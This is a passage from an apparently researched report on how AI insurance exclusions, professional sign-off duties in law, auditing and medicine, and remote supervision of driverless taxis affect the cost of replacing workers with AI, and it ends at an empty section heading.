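Insurers have filed AI exclusions with US state regulators in large numbers. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There had been none in mid-2025. By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and Berkley had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions.

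A filing allows an insurer to use a form, which the insurer may then attach to every policy it sells or to none. An insurer that files one form in 50 places creates 50 records. The 2,369 records average about 47 per jurisdiction, spread over several types of insurance. The trade-press headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* treats these records as policies.

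Nobody seems to know how many policies carry the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the ISO forms and told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In May, Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported that exclusions weren't yet widespread in professional liability and that most E&O policies still didn't mention AI. Brokers had seen sweeping exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes insurers as "fleeing" from AI risk, but Jeziorski runs a brokerage and gives no figures. The reports from May are more convincing, though they may already be out of date.

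### Policies written for AI

Specialist insurers now sell the cover that other insurers are removing. Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised its top limit to $25 million in January 2026. According to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, the policy pays for clients' financial losses from AI errors, as well as for wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private information, property damage and some regulatory fines. It pays at most $5 million for any one model. If a single model caused a loss of $110 million, the sum Wolf River Electric wants from Google, the insured firm would have to find at least $105 million elsewhere.

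Armilla advertises its coverage limits but not its prices, which its underwriters set after a technical review of each system. Armilla (2026) says that every policy comes with an independent certification of the AI. Armilla also arranges performance warranties, which back promises about a model's accuracy. MKIII, for example, used one to guarantee the accuracy of its loan model to lenders. A warranty like this could replace some of a buyer's own checking, since the buyer gets compensation if the model falls short.

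Other insurers rely on an outside test. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained insurance for them through a certificate called AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. By the rule for clean samples, even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate in a typical category was below about 0.7% in situations like those tested. The tests were deliberately hostile, so agents may fail less often with ordinary customers. But at that rate, an agent that takes a million calls a year could fail thousands of times.

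Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that had raised $10 million by October, wants to combine insurance with constant monitoring. It plans to watch every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

### When cover depends on human review

The broadest AI exclusions remove cover for AI-assisted work whether or not a person has reviewed it. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, warns that an insurer using the ISO form could refuse a claim over a faulty AI-assisted drawing even if staff had approved it. Such an exclusion discourages a firm from using AI, but gives it no reason to have AI assist employees rather than replace them, because the firm loses cover either way. Insurance would directly slow the replacement of workers if it paid only when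 a person had checked the AI's work.

Policies that don't mention AI give human workers more of an advantage. Francis-Pike and colleagues explain that an underwriter may cover a professional's failure to spot an AI error, but not a fault in the firm's own software. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that insurers may even argue that a professional who passes on unchecked AI output hasn't provided a "professional service" at all. A firm that drops human review might therefore lose cover even if its policy doesn't change.

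Some firms negotiate a carve-back, which is an exception to a policy's AI exclusion. It restores cover for AI under human supervision but not for AI working alone. WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O* calls this the most common outcome of negotiations, but it is a press release, so it is weak evidence of how common carve-backs are.

| Wording | If a person reviewed the AI's work | If nobody did |
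|---|---|---|
| ISO's CG 40 47 (injury and property damage) | Excluded | Excluded |
| Berkley's and Hamilton's exclusions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Professional policy that doesn't mention AI | Probably covered | Open to dispute |
| Exclusion with an exception for supervised AI | Covered | Excluded |
| Armilla's AI policy | Covered up to the limit | Apparently covered up to the limit |

Armilla's entry is based on its advertised terms. These cover an AI agent's failure to pass a problem to a person and don't list human review as a condition, though an individual policy could still require human review.

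Insurers can also ask about review before they sell a policy. Hopkins suggests first asking applicants who will check the output and what qualifications they have. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect firms with strong controls to get better prices and terms. But in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, an expert said he couldn't confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive test for insurers. An applicant's answers may matter more after a loss. If a firm said its lawyers check everything but later stopped the checks without telling its insurer, the insurer would have grounds to contest a claim.

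An insurer's requirement that humans review AI work could cost a firm far more than the insurance is worth. Suppose a firm handles 5,000 tasks a year, each review costs $86, and the model is good enough that a review prevents only $36 of expected loss. Reviewing every task then costs the firm a net $250,000 a year. If the only other benefit of reviewing is keeping a policy with an expected payout of $10,000, most firms would do better to drop the policy. The requirement would limit the replacement of workers mainly where a client or regulator insists on insurance, or where one uninsured claim could ruin the firm. It would also matter much less if the insurer accepted one supervisor checking a sample as human oversight.

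### The precedent of cyber insurance

About twenty years ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies were covering hacking and data breaches, risks they had never priced. They added exclusions, and a large market for separate cyber policies developed. Lyons sees the same pattern happening faster with AI. Businesses kept using computers while insurers worked out the terms, so on this view the gap in AI cover will also pass without much effect on adoption.

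Demand for AI cover is strong. More than 90% of the companies that Jia and colleagues surveyed wanted it, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums. Competition may also limit exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that sweeping exclusions could make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Lam argues that exclusions can also help keep ordinary insurance available, because without them underwriters might refuse a customer altogether.

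The parallel is imperfect because businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO took cyber risks out of general liability policies. Rosanes notes that no "admitted" product, sold by an insurer licensed by the customer's state, yet replaces the cover that the AI exclusions remove. Specialist policies exist outside that market, but Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes them as early products that few firms have adopted. Cover for a single AI failure may also be split between several policies, each with its own exclusion. Some companies are considering captives, which are insurers they own, but a captive leaves the loss within the corporate group.

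The early cyber market also offered only low limits, which are the harder problem for AI insurance. Buyers willing to pay 10% more would add about $1,000 to the $10,720 premium in the earlier example, but insuring the fully shared fault would add $78,480. Large employers could afford this, since at GPT-5.5's estimated saving of $220 a task, the extra premium would use up 7% of the saving on 5,000 tasks a year. An employer with only 300 tasks a year would pay more in extra premium than it saved by using AI.

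A gap in cover can keep a firm from selling AI work to customers that require insurance. Gallagher says many public agencies assume that a contractor's standard policy still provides broad protection, so a contractor whose policy excludes AI might unknowingly fail to meet the insurance terms of its contract. Armilla claims in a guide for AI vendors that large American companies now require AI insurance from their suppliers, although it has an interest in saying so.

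None of these insurers, brokers and lawyers names a firm that held back or reversed an AI deployment because it couldn't get insurance. Such cases may exist, since firms seldom announce these decisions. In Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the head of the company behind AIUC-1 says that hallucinations, data leaks and similar risks keep businesses from using agents at scale. He gives no examples, and a firm could fear those risks even with full insurance. When Jia and colleagues asked companies what made AI hard to introduce, about a third cited a shortage of talent and about a third cited poor or badly integrated data. Resistance from staff or customers was another leading obstacle in France and Germany. Lack of insurance was not among the main obstacles.

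Small firms may also operate without insurance because of the judgment-proof problem. If an uninsured firm can't pay a claim, most of the cost falls on the client. An exclusion is therefore more likely to protect jobs at firms with enough assets to fear a large claim than at firms that could escape one by going bankrupt.

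## Work that a licensed professional must sign: law, accounting and medicine

Insurance can cover a client's losses, but for some work the law also requires a named person to answer for the result. A lawyer signs a court filing, an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, and a doctor signs a prescription. If AI drafts the filing or recommends the drug, the employer still has to pay a licensed professional to sign.

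### How sign-off works

When a named person, usually a licensed one, signs off on a piece of work, they formally accept responsibility for it. A state or professional body grants the licence after training and exams, and only licence holders may do certain work. The signer owes the client a duty of care, which means working as carefully as a competent member of the profession would. A client harmed by careless work can sue for malpractice, and the signer's insurer usually pays. The licensing body can also suspend the signer or revoke the licence, which insurance cannot reverse.

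Suppose a licence raises an accountant's pay by $60,000 a year for the remaining 20 years of a career, or $1.2 million. If each careless signature carries a one in 10,000 chance of losing the licence, it costs the accountant $120 in expected pay. That risk gives the accountant a reason to check the work even when an insurer would compensate the client, but an AI system doesn't face it because it has no licence.

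A sign-off requirement protects the signer's job but not the jobs of the people who prepare the work. Suppose a law firm handles 1,600 contracts a year. Juniors spend four hours on each contract at $75 an hour, and a partner spends an hour reviewing it at $200. If everyone works 1,600 hours a year, the firm needs one partner and four juniors, and each contract costs $500. If AI does the juniors' work and the partner takes an hour and a half to check it, the firm needs one and a half partners and no juniors, and each contract costs about $300. AI would save the firm money unless the partner needed more than two and a half hours per contract.

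### Lawyers' duty to check

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* describes the opinion's main subjects as competence in using the tools, protecting client information and communicating with clients. The opinion isn't binding, but it interprets ABA model rules that most US states have adopted in some form, and state bodies can discipline lawyers who break those rules.

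Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer might want AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool on some of them and found its summaries accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the others. The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts the lawyer must check. A lawyer who checked 20 summaries and found no errors could be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%.

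The opinion also accepts that a lawyer may need to check less after good experience with a tool. An article in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance", because the tools keep changing. These changes are a serious problem for case research, where a single invented case can bring a penalty, but less so for a batch of contracts, because the firm can check another sample.

Court filings that cite invented cases are the best-documented examples of professionals failing to check AI output. In June 2023, a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists similar decisions and the resulting penalties. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's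 *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill. The database grew by about five decisions a day between those dates, although some of the additions may be older decisions.

These numbers don't measure how often lawyers' AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year, and many of the people in the database were representing themselves. Fines on lawyers have mostly been small, but some judges have gone further. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines weren't deterring anyone.

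Few checks are cheaper than looking up whether a case exists. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes two minutes to look up, the check costs $200 at $300 an hour. If the fine for citing an invented case is $5,000, the check is worth paying for when there is more than a 4% chance that the brief contains one and the court notices. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI tools built for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Today's tools may do better, but lawyers who skip the check probably do so because they underestimate the risk, not because the check is expensive.

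Software can do much of the work of checking citations. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and one US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer and needs someone who understands the law. The spread of invented cases is therefore weak evidence that checking makes AI too expensive for lawyers to use. It is better evidence that lawyers don't always check, even when they have a duty to.

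The ABA's rules on fees may do more to slow AI's adoption. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for the time spent instructing the AI and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours saved. If AI cuts a $1,200 job from four hours to one, the fee falls to $300, and the firm loses revenue unless it finds other clients or changes how it charges. A firm may therefore have reason to keep drafting by hand even when using AI and fully checking its work would be cheaper for the client.

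### A law firm in which AI does the drafting

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a firm that offers its services through AI. A commercial litigator and a quantum physicist founded the firm, which initially helped businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The Law Gazette described the firm as a start-up with five employees.

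Garfield drafts claim forms, settlement letters and replies to documents, and charges £2 per letter, according to the New Law Journal. At £120 an hour, one minute of a solicitor's time costs £2. The price is therefore viable only if solicitors spend little time on each letter, or if other fees pay for their time.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield on several conditions. Its AI system takes a step only with the client's approval, and the firm must supervise and monitor the system, with closer oversight just after launch. Named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's output and for anything that goes wrong. Like other regulated firms, Garfield must also carry minimum insurance, which for most law firms run as companies is £3 million per claim, or 300 times the largest debt Garfield handled at launch.

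The SRA also reduced the risk by limiting what the system does. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that Garfield can't propose case law, so it can't cite an invented case, and that it doesn't advise clients on whether they have a good case. It works only for claimants. They know whether the customer paid the invoice, which is often what matters most in a simple debt claim, but they may not notice a legal mistake.

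Garfield has kept the signer but replaced the person who drafts each letter, and clients do part of the checking. It probably hasn't cost many solicitors their jobs, because few businesses would pay a solicitor several hundred pounds to chase a small debt. The arrangement still matters to the wider question of replacing workers because the SRA didn't require a solicitor to read everything. The SRA's approach isn't limited to Garfield. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* discusses a second AI-enabled English firm, LawFairy.

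### Who answers for an audit

A company's directors or managers are responsible for its accounts, and the auditor for an opinion on whether those accounts are fairly stated. That opinion is based on "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. In the United States, the audit firm signs the opinion and names the lead partner in a public filing. In the United Kingdom, the lead partner signs in their own name on the firm's behalf. In both countries, the partner must supervise the staff who gather the evidence, whatever software they use.

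Regulators have so far applied these duties to AI instead of creating separate ones. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, asked firms about generative AI in 2024. Firms said that staff who used it remained responsible for the results, and that they expected supervisors to review the work as closely as any other. The board also changed its standards on using technology to analyse data, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under the changes, auditors must consider whether electronic information is reliable and follow up the items their software picks out.

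In 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they had procedures for approving automated tools but generally didn't measure how the tools affected audit quality. If firms don't know whether a tool catches more misstatements than their staff do, they can't tell how much human work it could safely replace.

AI can create work for auditors. Suppose a company has a million accounting entries, and the auditor normally tests 300 of them at 20 minutes each, which takes 100 hours. If AI examines every entry and marks 0.5% as unusual, staff must investigate 5,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 833 hours. The audit may be much better, but it needs more people unless the tool marks fewer entries or can explain most of them itself.

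The best evidence on jobs in auditing predates chatbots. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (2022), Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues studied the 36 largest US audit firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's AI investment was associated with a 5% fall in the chance that a client later had to correct its accounts, and a 0.9% fall in fees. It was also associated with 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, with the losses mainly among juniors. Firms that invested more in AI may have differed in other ways, but the results are what one would expect if the law protects partners' jobs but not those of the staff who prepare the work.

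More recent figures also support this, though less clearly. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that the accounting firm PwC planned to cut its US hiring of new associates by about a third over three years, according to an internal presentation. The presentation gave AI as one reason, but PwC was also moving work to cheaper countries, and fewer of its employees were leaving. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, also from 2025, Choi and Xie found that accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Whether these gains replace any accountants depends on how many more clients a firm can find.

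In 2025, Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a consulting report, not an audit. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and gave up the final instalment of its fee. The government said the recommendations hadn't changed.

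No licensed professional had to sign that report the way an auditor signs an opinion. Requiring a signature might have made someone check the references, but the lawyers in Charlotin's database had signed their filings too. The case is better evidence that a well-known firm can skip an easy check when it expects the client not to look.

### One radiologist instead of two

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the programme calls a woman back if they agree that something looks suspicious. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.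 The radiologists could also see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the number of readings and the cancers found. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after following the women for two years to count interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
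| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the AI method was no more than 18% worse on this measure, within the researchers' preset limit of 20%. Interval cancers matter more than the extra cancers found at screening, because some of those would never have caused harm. The interval cancer result is evidence against the worry that a second human reader was catching many cancers that the AI would miss.

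In the MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography screening, a radiologist still read every scan. Each scan had 1.15 readings on average with AI and 2.07 without it. If one radiologist must always read the scan, AI can't reduce readings by much more than half, and MASAI has already come close to that. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram, so the same method would have no second reader to replace.

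The 44% saving is also modest in absolute terms. At 50 readings an hour, a rate the MASAI researchers used in an earlier estimate, 48,444 fewer readings save about 970 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one radiologist, in a programme that screened 53,000 women.

### Radiologists who disagree with AI

A radiologist who makes the final decision can still be sued for overruling the AI. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a malpractice case. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one version and lung cancer in the other. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

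| Share who held the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right and the radiologist wrong, but an AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection. The harsher judgment is partly reasonable, because ignoring a correct warning may well be careless. But jurors see only the case that went wrong, and the radiologist may have rightly dismissed hundreds of false alarms before it. Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient.

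Suppose an AI wrongly flags 80 scans for every one where it catches something the radiologist would have missed. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might order another scan for all 81 patients. At $300 a scan, this costs $24,300, far more than the AI is likely to save in reading time. The radiologist's liability could therefore use up much of the saving, even though it wouldn't keep AI out of the hospital. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because its participants read a short summary online, alone, and didn't have to agree on a verdict.

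### Radiologists' jobs and pay

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. In a September 2025 essay for *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that US radiology training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates had never been higher.

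The need for a signature is only one explanation for the rise in radiologists' pay. Mousa also notes that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, that many AI tools cover a single condition, and that hospitals order more scans when reading gets quicker. A hospital that used AI alone might also lose its insurance cover for the reading. Since all of these help to raise pay, the rise doesn't show how much work AI would do if the law allowed it to report on scans alone. Medicine has come close to allowing this in a few cases.

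### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that analyses photographs of the retina and determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and no doctor has to interpret them.

Abràmoff and colleagues had tested the system on 900 patients at ten clinics. It identified 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the system refers about 87 of them to a specialist and misses 13. It also refers about 84 of the other 900, so the specialist examines about 171 people instead of 1,000.

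Nobody signs the individual result, so the developer has accepted liability for the system's mistakes and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has supported this approach since 2019 because it considers the developer of an autonomous system best placed to manage the risk. One narrow test with a measured error rate is much easier to insure than a system that gives general medical advice would be.

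Removing the doctor did not lead to rapid adoption. Wu and colleagues searched a large US database of insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 claims for this kind of AI eye screening. The database doesn't include every claim, but nearly 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes and should have their eyes checked regularly. Clinics have to buy a camera, train staff, find time to take the pictures and get paid for the screening. The need to reorganise work explains the slow adoption better than verification or liability costs in this case, because there is no reviewer to pay and the developer bears the liability.

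### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, contains the terms. The system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't prescribe controlled substances or change a dose.

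Patients prove their identity and send a photograph of the label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, and patients then answer questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. If everything fits the guidelines, the system sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise, it sends the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and ask a doctor to review it.

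Human review decreases in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of decisions each month. Published descriptions of these stages differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, which would take much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample.

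The pilot keeps a licensed prescriber's name on each prescription but removes some of the disciplinary risk that normally comes with it. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline the prescriber merely for relying on the AI, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. The agreement requires the company to have enough financial resources but sets no minimum for malpractice insurance.

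Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same piece, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't yet decided whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs. She also thinks most of the drugs are low-risk. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) is more worried and argues that AI companies are trying to avoid the liability that clinicians still face.

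The results from the first five months are mixed but fairly encouraging. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The AI sent the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

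At these rates, doctors would handle about 32 to 35 of every 100 requests in the pilot's last stage, counting the 28 that the AI passes on and the sample. But seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage, so a doctor was still approving every renewal, though AI had replaced some of the work of questioning patients.

The reviewers worked with Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents but also no solid evidence of benefits. Rare harm would be easy to miss. If one renewal in 5,000 caused a serious injury, the chance of seeing at least one among 1,250 patients with one renewal each would be only 22%.

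Doctronic charges patients $4, which it says covers checking their identity and retrieving their records. At $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of a doctor's time. As with Garfield's £2 letters, the price is hard to sustain if a licensed person has to read everything.

Utah has already moved on to harder cases. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a pilot with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric prescriptions and passes patients to a clinician if they show signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. As in the Doctronic agreement, the state has waived licensing enforcement but not liability. In September, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients and reviews those for the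 next 500 within a day, and that doctors then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA approval. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A company that expands because of that signal may have to put a doctor back into every decision if the FDA later intervenes.

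### Drafters, second checkers and signers

The three professions have given up different people's work to AI.

| Work | What AI has taken over | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | Much of the first draft | The lawyer who signs |
| Small debt claims at Garfield | Drafting, and much of the review of each letter | Named solicitors and the firm |
| Auditing | Some of the juniors' testing | The audit firm and lead partner |
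| Breast screening in MASAI | The second reading of most scans | The radiologists who read the scans |
| Diabetic eye screening | The specialist's reading of the photographs | The developer |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Questioning patients, with the decision planned to follow | Unsettled between company and prescriber |

In law and accounting, the workers AI has replaced are mostly drafters, because a senior person was already going to read the documents that juniors produce. AI can replace a second checker only where two people did the same job, which is rare outside medicine. It has replaced the professional who signs only where the task is narrow and the system can pass difficult cases to a person. In eye screening, one such task, a trial had also measured the error rate against a known right answer, and a company had agreed to pay for mistakes.

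Law and auditing could meet some of those conditions. A regulator could test how often an AI system gets a simple debt claim wrong and require its maker to insure the result. Audit opinions would be much harder to test, because fraud may stay hidden for years and regulators have no quick way to score an auditor's judgment.

### Protecting clients or protecting incomes

Economists have long objected that licences raise professionals' incomes by keeping out competitors. Kleiner and Krueger estimated in 2013 that US workers with a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. Kleiner and Kudrle's 2000 study of dentistry found that stricter licensing raised prices without improving patients' teeth, which suggests that higher pay doesn't always reflect better work. On this view, a rule that a professional must sign AI's work is another barrier to competition, and the professionals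 who write the rules have an interest in keeping it.

Some of the evidence above fits this objection. Radiologists' pay has risen while the number of training places limits how many people can enter the field. Audit firms that invested in AI employed fewer juniors, but their fees hardly fell. The ABA's billing rule is evidence against the objection, because it bars lawyers who charge by the hour from billing clients for the time AI saves.

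The usual argument for requiring a licensed professional's signature is that clients can't judge the work themselves. A patient can't tell whether two drugs interact dangerously, and an investor can't inspect a company's books. A lawsuit comes too late for someone who has been seriously hurt, and is worth little if the defendant can't pay. A professional who could lose a career has a reason to be careful beforehand. This argument is convincing only if the signer checks the work, and experiments on automation bias show that people often miss AI's mistakes.

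The dispute over Utah's pilot is about how doctors handle refills now. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and watch for side effects, and it asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact. If that is right, the AI's questions may be a more thorough check than the clinician's signature they replace, and the board is comparing the AI with a standard that doctors don't always meet.

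The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot, since a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That was a good reason in April, but it won't apply once the doctor stops. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' full health records, and compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. Ordinary practice is the right standard, but the pilot's main benchmark so far is whether doctors agree with the AI. To find out whether the signature protects patients, Utah would have to compare how often patients are harmed after AI renewals and after ordinary ones.

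## Driverless vehicles: supervision and crash liability

In Utah's pilot program, a doctor can still overrule the AI before a patient gets the drug. A driverless taxi has no driver to correct its mistakes or take liability for a crash, so the company that runs it has to do both. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes enough about its driverless taxis to estimate what supervision and crash liability cost.

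### From a safety driver to an empty seat

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. This saves no labour, because every car still needs a paid person. When the company thinks the software is good enough, it removes the driver and has remote staff help many cars at once. It may also need permission to carry passengers. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether cars may drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may take paying passengers, while Arizona has required much less.

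Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

A self-driving car with a safety driver isn't necessarily safer than an ordinary taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile in San Francisco as Uber drivers did. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than either. But companies remove the safety driver only from their better systems, so the comparison doesn't show that supervision made the cars less safe.

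### The cost of remote help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how many vehicles each remote operator covers. Waymo called the ratio confidential in its reply (McNamara, 2026), but reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, which works out to roughly 43 cars per agent. Half of the agents were in the Philippines.

Some of those cars are parked or charging, so the number on the road per agent is lower. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the fleet drove more than four million miles a week. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 267,000 hours of driving. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours a week, so each agent covers about 23 moving cars. The table assumes a driver costs $25 an hour and a remote agent $40, a US rate that is probably too high for the agents in the Philippines.

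| Supervision | Moving cars per person | Cost per hour of driving | Share of a driver's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in every car | 1 | $25.00 | 100% |
| One remote operator for three cars | 3 | $13.33 | 53% |
| Waymo in February 2026 | 23 | $1.76 | 7% |

Waymo's figure falls to $1.18 if the cars average 10 miles an hour and rises to $2.94 if they average 25. In all these cases, supervision uses up far less of the saving than in GDPval's office tasks, where a review costs 24% as much as doing the work by hand.

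The middle row resembles a rule that China reportedly had for years and has since loosened. According to a comment reposted by Human Progress, regulators there wanted one remote operator for every three cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs. Such a rule can protect jobs even if the cars rarely need help.

Waymo's agents cost so little because they don't watch the cars. A car sends a query when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, and an agent usually answers within seconds. McNamara says that the car resolves most queries itself before the answer arrives, and that it can reject the agent's advice. As when only doubtful documents are sent to a reviewer, some errors may never reach a person, because a car can misread the road without detecting any ambiguity.

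Remote agents are also only a small part of the staff. Waymo employs or contracts people to clean, charge, repair and recover its cars, and a taxi driver does some of that work without extra pay. The saving per car is therefore smaller than it appears from the table.

Other companies supervise differently. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Markey's office (2026) criticised the companies for disclosing so little and found a "patchwork of safety practices". Without more disclosure, nobody outside the industry can tell whether Waymo's ratio is typical.

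### Crashes and claims

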